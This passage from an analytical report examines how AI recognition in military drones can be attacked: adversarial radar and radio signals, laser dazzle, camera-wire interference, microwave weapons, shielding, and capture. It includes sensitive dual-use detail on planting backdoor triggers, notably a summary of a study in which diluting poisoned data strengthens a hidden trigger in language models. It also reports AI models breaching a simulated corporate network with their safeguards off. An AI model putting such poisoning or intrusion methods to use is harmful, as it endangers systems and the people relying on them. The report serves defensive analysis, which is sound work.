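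They also searched for the best positions on only a few images. Lemeire and colleagues focused on placement. They simulated four 30-centimetre reflectors on and around each MSTAR vehicle and optimised their positions and angles without assuming that the attacker knew where the radar would be. The reflectors caused the model to misidentify 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Reflectors with random positions and tilts, covering the same directions, caused only 7.4% to be misidentified, so the attack depends on a weakness in the model and not just on adding bright spots. Eight optimised reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. When the attacker knew the radar's angle exactly, the rate reached 99.2%.

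These figures don't contradict RAND's, because Lemeire and colleagues counted vehicles given the wrong type rather than vehicles hidden from detection, and they didn't test whether retraining would help. Their simulation also leaves out radar shadows and reflections between the vehicle and the plates. If the vehicle moves, someone may have to realign the reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues know of no published flight test of any such attack.

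Adversarial training is effective for SAR models too, but *ARMOR* (2026) notes that here as well it often needs a larger network.

### Deception that fools the analyst too

RAND's main argument about radar is that it would make no sense for an enemy with a transmitter to limit itself to subtle noise that fools only AI. With a record-and-replay device, the enemy could add noise or false objects anywhere in a SAR image. Because the false information would be in the image itself, a human analyst would be as likely as a model to be fooled. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI recognition doesn't appear to add a weakness to SAR that an enemy would exploit in practice.

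Radar engineers have studied this kind of deception as a subject in its own right. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) cites a series of papers on placing false targets, or entire false scenes, in SAR images. A convincing false object is hard to create because it has to match the radar's changing position from pulse to pulse, so the enemy must track the aircraft or satellite carrying the radar very accurately. RAND didn't test whether an enemy could do this.

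The argument is weaker where full deception is too difficult. An enemy that can't forge a convincing scene may still mislead the model with a smaller change, especially since RAND's own scenario assumes that people can examine only a small share of the material. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) designed such a change to resemble what a jammer could produce with limited energy, but so far they describe physical use only as a possibility.

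### Disguised voices and hidden drones

RAND also tested signals intelligence, the gathering of information from intercepted transmissions, where the enemy controls the signal from the start. The test used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and a model that picks the speaker from a list of known voices. Zhang and colleagues compared an adversarial change, too slight for a listener to notice, with three cruder ones.

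| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial change | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The crude methods mostly did better, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the adversarial one, because its inventors designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech, not ones that identify speakers. It made a transcription program render "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", and Zhang and colleagues could make it succeed 100% of the time on digital files, but it stopped working when they played the recording into a microphone and sent it by radio. Another group's later method succeeded 70–100% of the time through the air, though such tests generally place the loudspeaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room.

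The result for the lower sampling rate may matter more, because a cut of just 10% significantly reduced the model's accuracy even though listeners couldn't hear the difference. Exploiting this weakness took no knowledge of AI, but it is fairly easy to fix by training on recordings with many sampling rates or converting them all to the lowest one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI could bring additional risks for speech recognition, a conclusion they did not reach for SAR.

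An earlier report left out the analysis of radar and similar emissions, a main part of signals intelligence, partly so that it could remain unclassified. Newer papers on radio-signal models help fill that gap. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a sender slightly alters its own signal so that an eavesdropper's model misidentifies the modulation, although the test used only a public dataset.

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) went further by transmitting an attack against models that detect drones by their radio signals. In digital tests that assumed the attacker knew the model fully, a tailored signal cut average precision for one commercial drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom, almost to zero, while the model continued to detect other drones. Random noise had a negligible effect. The tailored signal still worked when sent through real radio channels at various ranges.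 This is the opposite of RAND's result for voices and some of the better evidence that a model can add a weakness of its own.

### Attacks on jamming recognition

Some radars use a model to identify the type of jamming they face, which helps them choose a countermeasure. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies how a jammer could mislead such a model by slightly altering its signal. The altered signal must still jam the radar, since fooling the model doesn't help the jammer if its false target no longer appears on the radar.

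Researchers simulated ten types of jamming, because real military data is classified, and trained nine models that each recognised more than 98% of the unaltered signals. They designed attacks on each model and tried them on the other eight. No alteration exceeded 5% of the signal's maximum permitted amplitude. The attacks succeeded 67.01% of the time on average, compared with 56.65% for the best existing method. They transferred less well between models with very different designs, and the lowest average success rate for such a combination was 43%.

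Much as designers of printed patches vary the distance and light, Xing and colleagues had their software apply random timing shifts, phase changes and noise while it designed the attack. They later tested the finished signals under similar distortions:

- **Clock drift.** The attack still worked on 100% of signals after shifts of up to 30 samples in either direction, in a signal 2,000 samples long. Older methods fell to about 72% at some settings.
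- **Phase rotation.** It also stayed at 100% through a full circle of rotation.
- **Noise.** It kept working for roughly as long as the model could still recognise unaltered signals.

The 100% figures come from 256 signals that the researchers had screened beforehand, with attacks designed on one model, so they don't show how often the attacks would succeed against an unknown radar. After the radar's filtering, the strongest false target lost no power, but the background noise rose by 5.8 dB, or almost fourfold. Xing and colleagues consider that tolerable for the jammer, though a radar that monitors its noise level might detect the increase.

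The method is also far from ready for use. Each altered signal took about 0.8 seconds to compute, while the simulated radar pulse lasted 20 microseconds. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this is too slow for combat and that they haven't yet transmitted the signals over the air. Their simulation also omits echoes that arrive by several paths and some effects of fast movement.

### Learned and classical imaging

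The models described so far recognise something in a signal or a finished image. AI can also produce the image from the radar echoes, and one study found it harder to deceive at this task than conventional software. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) examined short-range imaging of the kind airports use to screen passengers, comparing five classical algorithms with five that rely on training. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the system and transmitted into its receiver to erase an object from the image or replace it with another.

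| Attack | Power used against classical algorithms | Power used against learned algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the object | 0.23 | 4.6 |
| Replace the object | 0.38 | 1.5 |

These averages are multiples of the imaging system's own signal power. One learned algorithm raises the average for the learned algorithms considerably, because attacking it took 12.5 times the system's power. But even the learned algorithm that was easiest to attack required over three times as much power as the hardest classical one. Attacks on the learned algorithms also erased images less convincingly. When Dorje and colleagues limited the attacker to a tenth of the system's power, the classical images scored an average of 0.74 for similarity to the intended blank image, where 1 means identical, while the learned ones scored 0.17.

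A likely reason is that most of the classical methods add up the received signals in a fixed way, so whatever the attacker adds goes straight into the image. A trained model has learned what images normally look like, so it may suppress part of the false signal.

The comparison has a serious flaw, however. Three of the five learned algorithms worked only on simulated data, and the researchers trained the other two on it. The setting was also unlike a battlefield, with the object about 23 centimetres from the sensor. Dorje and colleagues measured real imaging and attack signals but combined them in software, because cheap hardware can't synchronise the two transmitters precisely enough. Their result justifies testing learned imaging in military radar, but not yet relying on it.

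### When AI adds a weakness

Replacing the model with a trained person or a conventional program and repeating the attack can show whether AI is responsible for a weakness. A replayed radar pulse would still produce a false aircraft on the screen, so that weakness belongs to the radar itself. A human listener can cope with a slightly lower sampling rate, so a model that fails under the same change has a weakness of its own. In the imaging study, going back to conventional programs would make the attack easier.

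Whether to use a model that an enemy can sometimes fool also depends on what the army would use instead. If it has too few analysts to examine every radar image, most images may go unexamined without the model. Similarly, a radar without a jamming recogniser has no label for the jamming at all. But a wrong label can be worse than none if it makes the radar switch to a countermeasure that helps the jammer. Designers could limit that risk by keeping a default response that works tolerably against most jamming, and letting the model override it only when other evidence supports its label.

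## Dazzling sensors and disrupting electronics

Attacks with light or radio energy can stop a camera or radar from working properly, leaving the recognition model with damaged data or none at all. By contrast, a sensor that accepts a false signal is still working as its designers intended.

| Attack | What reaches the drone | What the model receives | When the attack stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser dazzle | Intense light through the lens | A white patch or bright stripes | The picture recovers, unless the laser burned the sensor |
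| Induced interference | Radio waves, picked up by the camera's wiring | Missing rows, noise and false colours | The picture normally recovers |
| False laser echoes | Light pulses timed to look like reflections | A wrong distance | The distance is right again |
| High-power microwaves | Strong radio energy in much of the wiring | Corrupted data, or nothing if the computer stops | The computer may restart, but burned circuits stay broken |

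### Blinding a camera with light

Each pixel of a camera collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. Once the pixel is full, more light doesn't change its reading. A laser fills the pixels where it lands, and light scattered inside the lens fills others around them. The model gets a white patch with no information about the scene behind it.

A weak light source can dazzle a camera at close range. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) reports significant dazzling of a Dell Inspiron camera by a 5-milliwatt source with a spot about 3.5 millimetres across, or roughly 50 milliwatts per square centimetre. Producing the same intensity at a drone takes about 100 watts if the beam has spread to half a metre across. A beam 10 centimetres wide needs only 4 watts, but someone has to keep it on the lens while the drone moves.

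Many cheap cameras expose the rows of an image one after another, so a flashing light leaves bright stripes across it. *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024) cites research on how changing laser light disrupts template matching in thermal images. The trackers that steer drones through their final approach use a method similar to template matching.

An optical filter can block a laser if the drone's owner knows the laser's wavelength, but it also removes that part of the scene's light and does nothing against a laser of another colour. *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025) cites work on other defences, including self-activating liquid-crystal devices and optical elements that reduce the risk of damage. An element that spreads the laser's energy over more pixels also blurs the picture, so software has to sharpen it.

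A trained network can do this well, but it has to guess what the saturated pixels would have shown. For a drone looking for trucks, a convincing picture of an empty road may be worse than a white patch, which at least shows that part of the image is missing.

### False echoes for laser rangefinders

A laser rangefinder measures distance by timing a pulse of light to a surface and back. An echo from the ground 300 metres below takes 2 microseconds. If a false pulse arrives after 1 microsecond, and the receiver uses the first pulse it detects, the software records 150 metres. An autopilot that relies on this reading for altitude would climb unnecessarily.

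An enemy can make a distance look shorter only by predicting when the rangefinder will fire, and the designer can prevent this by varying the timing at random. As with radar, an enemy beside the target who waits for each pulse before sending a false one can only make the distance look longer, and a receiver that keeps the first strong return ignores the late pulse. These measures add little weight, and a barometer provides a rough check on height.

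### Interference in the camera's wiring

The cable between a camera's image sensor and its computer can act as an antenna. A radio wave induces a voltage in it, which can turn a 1 into a 0. Many commercial cameras detect the error with a checksum and discard the row of pixels. Later rows then move up to fill the gap. The colour filters over the pixels alternate from row to row, so the software assigns the wrong colours to the shifted rows, and a coloured stripe appears.

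Zhang, Yang and colleagues in Hong Kong and Hangzhou measured how this affects recognition in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024). They took 94 pairs of photographs of a street from a bridge, with interference in one photograph of each pair and none in the other. The following scores are the mean average precision of three models after extra training on the clean photographs.

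| Model | Clean | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.6% | 50.5% |
| Co-DETR | 90.3% | 88.4% |

YOLOv8 belongs to a family of fast models suited to small drones. It missed 92 objects because of the interference and reported 34 trucks that weren't there, apparently because it misclassified large striped areas as trucks. The comparison overstates Co-DETR's robustness, because all three models had trained on clean pictures of the same scenes, taken moments before or after the damaged ones. Without that training, Co-DETR's score fell from 31.6% to 26.8%, though this was still the smallest proportional loss.

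The attack used about 3 watts, with the probe only 2 centimetres from the cable. A later experiment in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an antenna 5 centimetres away, and the visible stripes disappeared at 20 centimetres. If the necessary power rises with the square of distance, producing the 5-centimetre effect at 100 metres would take 12 megawatts. The true figure could be very different, because that rule doesn't hold so close to an antenna. The waves were 3 to 12 metres long, and focusing such long waves into a narrow beam takes an antenna tens of metres wide. These experiments show how interference affects a model once it enters the system, but they don't show that an army could cause it from a useful distance.

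Checksums don't catch every kind of interference. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) disturbed the signal in an image sensor's analog circuits. The corrupted picture passed the usual digital checks, and its rainbow-like colours caused detection models to make significant errors.

### Detecting a corrupted frame

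Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels that manufacturers keep under an opaque cover and use to measure the sensor's own noise. These pixels should stay dark wherever the camera points. In the 2026 experiment, the brightest of them averaged about 50 on the sensor's scale without an attack and 680 with one.

Software can therefore flag a frame when the covered pixels vary too much. On one sensor, the threshold that made the two error rates equal missed 2.7% of attacked frames and falsely flagged 2.7% of clean ones. At 30 frames per second, that means nearly one false alarm per second, so Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several frames. The check takes about a seventh of a millisecond per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer.

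They also calculate that an attacker would have practically no chance of escaping detection for 30 frames in a row. This assumes that the frames are independent, the same weakness as in RAND's estimate for patches. An attack weak enough to escape the alarm may do little harm. Better support for the method than the calculation is that one sensor's black pixels reacted even when the stripes were barely noticeable.

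A drone maker may not be able to add this check to a commercial camera, because most manufacturers don't give users access to the covered pixels. The researchers had to mask ordinary pixels instead. According to them, a leading sensor manufacturer has confirmed that the method is feasible, and a firmware update could be enough. But detection doesn't restore the picture. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that discards ten frames travels almost 7 metres without camera images.

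### Microwaves against whole drones

High-power microwave weapons target all of a drone's electronics at once. ASME's *High-Powered Microwaves Knock Drones from the Sky* describes effects that range from jamming to the physical destruction of circuits. Even a temporary fault can bring down a quadcopter, which needs its computer to stay level. It can fall up to 44 metres during a three-second restart. A fixed-wing drone might glide through the same interruption.

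Public tests have gone well for the weapons:

| Test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| British Army, reported April 2025 | Several drones disabled at once |
| Epirus Leonidas, August 2025 | 61 of 61 drones disabled, 49 of them with one pulse |
| Epirus Leonidas, December 2025 | A drone controlled by optical fibre disabled |
| US Army prototype based on Leonidas, June 2026 | 12 of 12 drones fell |
| Aselsan Ejderha, reported November 2026 | 51 drones disabled at once |

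The British result comes from a government statement reported in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025). The American manufacturer Epirus announced both of its own results, the August one in Epirus (2025) and the one against the fibre drone in Epirus (2026). *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles) describes the June test, and *Defense firm's EMP 'Dragon' weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously* (Morales, 2026) covers the Turkish system.

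Epirus's August test is weaker evidence than the count of 61 drones suggests. The weapon fired in only about seven separate engagements across five scenarios, and drones hit by the same beam aren't independent evidence of its reliability. Epirus also arranged the event for spectators and didn't publish the range, and its announcement doesn't mention any shielding on the drones.

The result against fibre matters because fibre and on-board guidance protect a drone from jamming, but the drone still has the circuits that a microwave weapon attacks. The Pentagon now plans to try such weapons outside test ranges. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* that the department has selected four systems, and Scoles lists five bases for the trial.

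### How strong a field electronics must withstand

Engineers describe the strength of a radio wave by its electric field, in volts per metre (V/m). In free space, and far enough from the antenna, the field is

E = √(30 × EIRP) / r

where r is the distance in metres. EIRP, the effective radiated power, is what a transmitter would need if it radiated equally in all directions to be as strong as the actual beam. A 1-kilowatt transmitter whose antenna concentrates its power a thousandfold has an EIRP of 1 megawatt. The formula follows from spreading the EIRP over a sphere of area 4πr² and setting the result equal to E²/(120π), the power that the wave carries through each square metre.

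At 100 metres, 1 megawatt gives

√(30 × 1,000,000) / 100 ≈ 55 V/m

Most civilian product standards require much less. They usually take their test level from IEC 61000-4-3, an international test method. *Assessment on Radiated Susceptibility Testing Within the DoD and Industry* (Solis, 2018) compares these levels with American military ones. The table adds the UN rule for cars and the distance within which a 1-megawatt beam exceeds each level.

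| Equipment | Test level | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Home and office products (IEC 61000-6-1) | 3 V/m below 1 GHz | 1.8 km |
| Industrial products (IEC 61000-6-2) | 10 V/m below 1 GHz | 550 m |
| Cars (UN Regulation No. 10) | 30 V/m over most of 20 MHz–2 GHz | 180 m |
| US Army ground equipment (MIL-STD-461) | 50 V/m | 110 m |
| Most severe military equipment and airliner electronics | 200 V/m | 27 m |

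The gap was wider at microwave frequencies. In the 2005 editions that Solis used, which IEC has since revised, both IEC product standards fell to 1 V/m above 2 GHz and stopped at 2.7 GHz. The Army's level applies up to 18 GHz and optionally to 40 GHz. Navy and Air Force ground equipment has to withstand only 10 V/m below 1 GHz, the same as industrial products.

The current military edition dates from 17 April 2026. In Compliance's *MIL-STD-461H* says the edition adds no requirements, and its detailed list of changes includes none to these limits. Interference Technology expects the new edition to take time to work through procurement. A separate standard covers complete systems such as vehicles. Its 2010 edition, which the Pentagon has also replaced, set average fields of 41 to 267 V/m for ground systems, depending on frequency.

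The 200 V/m figure also comes from Interference Technology, which gives it as the highest level buyers may specify for both military equipment and commercial aircraft electronics. Airliner equipment can therefore face a tougher test than an Army ground radio. Solis reports that the Pentagon rated equipment tested only to commercial standards as high risk for Army ground systems and moderate risk for Navy and Air Force ground systems.

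A test level is the field strength at which a product must keep working. The test doesn't establish what strength would destroy it. A camera that passed at 3 V/m might survive 55 V/m, though its maker has never had to show that. Passing at 200 V/m also doesn't guarantee that equipment would survive a weapon, because the weapon's short pulses may be much stronger than the steady or modulated waves used in the test.

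### Adding a shield to a finished board

A closed metal box keeps radio waves out, and for microwaves the metal can be as thin as kitchen foil. Waves get in mainly through openings. A gap leaks badly once its length approaches half a wavelength. For shorter gaps, a common estimate is that the box weakens the field by a factor of λ/(2L), where λ is the wavelength and L is the length of the gap.

Suppose a commercial board that tolerates 3 V/m has to work in a field of 55 V/m at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. The box around it must weaken the field about 18 times, so no gap can be longer than 2.7 millimetres. An unprotected 9-millimetre opening for a USB socket would let in about 10 V/m, and several openings together would let in more.

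A camera also needs a hole for its lens. A metal tube in front of the lens, as long as it is wide, weakens radiation at this wavelength by roughly 30 dB, but it limits the view from the middle of the lens to about 53 degrees. A fine metal mesh keeps the wider view but blocks some light and reduces sharpness.

Wires are harder to protect, because a wire that passes through the wall of a metal case carries interference in with it. A filtered connector diverts high frequencies to the case and lets slower signals through. This works for a switch or a battery lead, although a filter for the large currents in motor cables is heavy. It doesn't work for a fast camera cable, because the camera's data use some of the same frequencies as the interference. That cable needs its own shield, joined to the case all the way round. The military test standard, *MIL-STD-461H*, requires laboratories to expose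 the first two metres of each cable to the test antenna.

Surge protectors limit the voltage on a wire and can save a chip from burning out. But they do nothing about interference below their threshold, which may still corrupt data or restart the computer. They also add capacitance, which can distort fast signals.

A recognition computer can also overheat in a sealed box. If it uses 15 watts in a box of 10 by 6 by 3 centimetres, the walls would become about 70°C hotter than the still air around them. Airflow in flight cools the box much better if a metal path carries heat from the chip to the wall, but the drone may overheat while it waits for take-off.

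The designer of a new board can choose shielded sockets, keep tracks short, put filters where wires enter, and leave bare metal around the edge for the shield to touch. The buyer of a finished board gets the maker's layout, often with plastic sockets on several sides and no room for filters. Interference Technology advises designing immunity into equipment instead of waiting to test the finished product. An outer box can still help, but the buyer may need a new carrier board for the box to work.

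Spare sensors can replace some of this protection. A thermal camera can keep working when a visible laser blinds the ordinary camera. But microwaves reach the wiring of both cameras and the computer they share.

Building more of the cheapest attack drones may make more sense than shielding each one. That strategy worked against missiles that cost far more than the drones they targeted, but a microwave pulse can disable every unshielded drone in its beam. Extra drones therefore help mainly if they arrive from different directions or at different times. In Epirus's August test, three drones came from each of two opposite sides, and the weapon disabled one group before turning to the other.

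## Hacking, capture and tampering

An enemy who can reach a drone's software or memory can attack it without burning out its circuits. Opportunities to do this begin long before take-off, as developers collect training images, often start from a model that somebody else trained, and load the result onto a commercial computer. Later updates give the enemy another way in, as do the drones that come down on its side of the front.

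| Point of entry | What an enemy could do | Main defence | What the defence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add images that teach the model a hidden fault | Records of where each image came from | Scenes that the enemy staged for genuine cameras |
| Pretrained model | Publish an altered model | A check of the file's signature | A dishonest or hacked publisher |
| Chips and program libraries | Plant a flaw, or exploit one already there | Inspection, and a list of all components | Flaws that only the enemy has found |
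| Updates | Send a false update | Signed updates | A stolen signing key |
| Network | Break into training or command computers | Access controls and monitoring | An unexpected way in |
| Lost drone | Read or run what is on board | Encryption and anti-tamper measures | A drone that still works |

### Backdoors

Crude poisoning of training data makes a model worse overall, which ordinary tests can detect. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. A recognition model with a backdoor might find every truck in its acceptance tests but later miss trucks with a yellow square on the door.

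An enemy may be able to plant a backdoor in a model without breaking into anything. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, warns that camouflage and deception can poison training data as well as fool a finished model. Suppose the enemy paints yellow squares on scrapped vehicles. Analysts correctly label the pictures "not a target", and the model may learn that a yellow square means no target. The usual answer to new camouflage is to retrain the model on footage of it, but the enemy can stage that footage in the same way.

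Nobody can test for every trigger. Even a three-by-three block of black or white pixels has about 156 million possible combinations of pattern and position in a 640-by-480 image. At 30 images per second, trying them all on one picture would take 60 days, or about 43,000 years if each pixel could be any of eight colours. Developers can search more efficiently, but finding no trigger doesn't prove that the model has none.

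The National Academies therefore recommend making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring the model in use for a drop in performance. Testers can plant a backdoor of their own to test the monitoring. Monitoring should be better at catching a general decline than a backdoor that hides a single truck, because the model reports no detections whether it misses the truck or the road is empty.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

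Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with good data can strengthen the poison's effect. They tested this on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, with roughly 8 and 4 billion trained values, and on a much smaller classifier of handwritten digits. An army that tries to dilute a few poisoned images with many good ones might therefore make the problem worse.

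In the main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

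| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Model | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Writes like a 19th-century person | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives harmful or hostile answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as 7 | Digit classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The digit classifier is the closest to a drone's recognition model. The researchers poisoned its training data with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The classifier rarely labelled other patched digits as 7 until the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. It still almost never mistook an unpatched digit for a 7, so a test on ordinary images would not have revealed the problem.

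Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on simple regression. Let *a* be the strength of the link that the model learns between the unwanted behaviour and the task (writing number lists), and *b* the strength of its link with the trigger (the name Michael). Every poisoned example contains both, so the data settle only the sum:

a + b = 1

Training tends to put most of the weight on *a*. The test questions don't involve number lists, so the behaviour doesn't appear. The clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which pushes *a* towards 0 and leaves *b* close to 1.

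Longer training doesn't explain the result. Qwen3-8B gave no German answers after the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone, and at most 4% with twenty times as many poisoned lists. But the effect needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and clean data isn't always necessary. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, Gemma-3-4b-it answered in German 74% of the time in one run.

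None of these models was a vehicle detector, and a person checking the digits would have spotted the false labels. Still, the result suggests that an army could train a test model on a suspicious batch of images, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by merging the batch with its own images. It would have to test the model trained on the full mixture, without knowing the trigger.

### Borrowed parts and signed updates

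DoD (2025), the US Defense Department's cybersecurity guide for AI, covers similar risks in bought components, including poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and compromised commercial products. It asks developers for a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program. When someone announces a flaw in a library, the list shows which systems use that library, but it doesn't help with undisclosed flaws. The National Academies warn that an adversary may have contributed code to an open-source component, or found a weakness in one and kept it secret.

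A digital signature protects a model or an update on its way to the drone. The developer's computer reduces the file to a short fingerprint and signs it with a private key. The drone recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Capturing a drone doesn't help the enemy forge updates, because the drone holds only the public key.

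A valid signature shows who signed a file but doesn't show that the file is sound. If an intruder alters the model before the developer signs it, every drone will accept it. The enemy could also install an old signed version with a known flaw, so the drone should reject any version number lower than its current one. Developers sometimes need to return to an older model because the new one performs badly, and they can do that safely by signing the older model again under a higher number.

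The private key is best kept on a computer with no network connection. This slows updates, which is a problem for an army that wants to respond to new paint within days.

### Breaking in over a network

Training data, models and signing keys are mostly stored on ordinary computers, often far from the fighting. The National Academies consider break-ins through ordinary software flaws the most important risk to military AI, and write that conventional threats often outweigh those specific to AI.

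AI has made such break-ins cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, in which two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
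|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an easier network, had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

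Some conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, though without passwords or internet access. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or human users, which meant less to search but also fewer ways in. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could escape notice on a defended military network. It does show that a hardened design alone no longer stops an attacker with a few hundred dollars, at least once that attacker is inside.

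One remedy for a foothold is zero trust, which requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and permission each time it asks for data, even inside the network. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Pentagon was applying zero trust only to its office and administrative networks, and recommended extending it to all the Air Force's AI systems. DoD leaves zero trust for AI outside its scope. Separating training computers from operational networks also helps, though it makes rapid retraining harder.

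Hacking is the least distinctively military of these threats, so it is hard to defend Horowitz's inclusion of it among the dangers that matter relatively less in the civilian world. The test network simulated a company, and criminals and spies have reasons to break into companies every day. The defences are also largely the same. DoD relies heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and puts weapons through the same basic authorisation process as its other computer systems. A military opponent may have more patience and better tools, but a bank and an army that use the same software library need to fix the same flaws in it.

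### The readable computer from Zaporizhzhia

The difference between military and civilian needs is clearer with capture. Some civilian manufacturers, notably makers of payment terminals and game consoles, prepare for skilled attackers who can take the device apart and study it. Most makers of cameras, drones and small computers don't, because a thief usually wants to sell the device rather than study it.

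Ukrainian officials say experts could read the AI computer from the July strike in Zaporizhzhia because it wasn't encrypted. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, and dev.ua report the same. But dev.ua and Meduza attribute the account to The New York Times in August 2026, so these reports are not independent confirmations.

The claim is plausible, because the officials could hardly have described the terrain images and target types without reading the memory. The newspaper's photographs of two other modules can't confirm or refute it, because a photograph can't show whether a memory is encrypted. Some of the drones had failed to explode and were largely intact, which gave the experts more to examine.

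The Jetson Orin supports encrypted storage, so the chip didn't prevent encryption. The developers of an experimental drone may have left it for later.

Russia and Ukraine both routinely take captured equipment apart. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes a Russian intelligence report written after specialists dissected a damaged Bumblebee, a drone that Ukrainian forces had flown on more than 1,000 combat missions. The report praised the drone's chips and predicted that "the technology will demonstrate its effectiveness". Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) lists 35 electronic components newly identified in enemy weapons, including a Jetson Orin in Russia's S-71 Monochrome cruise missile. Identifying a chip is much easier than recovering the model stored on it, and neither account mentions a recovered model.

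### What a captured drone gives away

| Found on board | What the enemy learns | How it helps with deception or defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trained values, or weights | How each pixel affects the answer | Designing a pattern against the exact model |
| Target types and detection thresholds | What the drone looks for, and how strong a match it needs | Building decoys of listed objects, or disguising vehicles as unlisted ones |
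| Terrain images | Likely routes and areas of operation | Placing guns along a route, or smoke over its landmarks |
| Camera | How much detail is visible at each distance | Choosing the size of a pattern |
| Radio keys | The order of frequency hops | Jamming or imitating the control link |

In RAND's small experiment, full knowledge of the model's weights made attacks only modestly more successful. Capturing the whole drone may help an enemy more, because it lets them find mistakes in their attacks in private. RAND's printed patches, for example, probably failed in the desert because they were far too small for the model. With a captured drone, enemy engineers can paint a truck, point the drone's own camera at it from various distances and repaint it until the detections stop.

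The enemy can do this without reading the weights if the drone still works and its output is visible. The black-box methods that need fewer than 1,000 queries would take less than two minutes of computing on a drone that processes ten images a second, although physical repainting takes far longer. The National Academies also describe model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. The reconstructed data could show which vehicles or conditions were rare in training.

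The same chapter concludes that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with normal protections. That seems reasonable for a model on a guarded server or in an aircraft that usually comes home, but much less so for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and never returns. The chapter also notes that attacks developed on a more accessible model may transfer to a less accessible one.

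### Locking a device that nobody is guarding

Encryption scrambles the stored model and maps with a key, typically 256 bits (32 bytes) long. An enemy who removes the memory chip cannot read them without the key. Encryption also makes the data faster to destroy, because erasing the key takes an instant, while overwriting gigabytes takes minutes. DoD describes erasing the key as a way to dispose of data in the cloud.

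A laptop's owner can type a password to unlock its encrypted files, but a drone may have to restart in mid-air with nobody there to enter one. If it carries its own key, an enemy who captures the drone captures the key too. A manufacturer can build the key into the processor so that software can use it but not copy it. This stops an enemy who has only the memory chip from reading the files, but a working drone still decrypts them whenever someone switches it on.

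Secure start-up makes it harder for an enemy to load a program that copies out the decrypted model. A small permanent program in the processor checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the recognition software. An attacker can still get in after the checks are over through a flaw in properly signed software, and a well-equipped laboratory can sometimes make a chip skip a check by disturbing its power supply.

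Payment terminals erase their keys when someone opens the case. The keys are stored in memory that needs constant power, and sensors cut that power if they detect tampering. A false alarm disables one terminal in a shop, but on a drone it can end the mission. A drone's sensors would have to distinguish tampering from vibration, cold or a rough launch. An enemy who captures several drones can also open the first few to learn where the sensors are.

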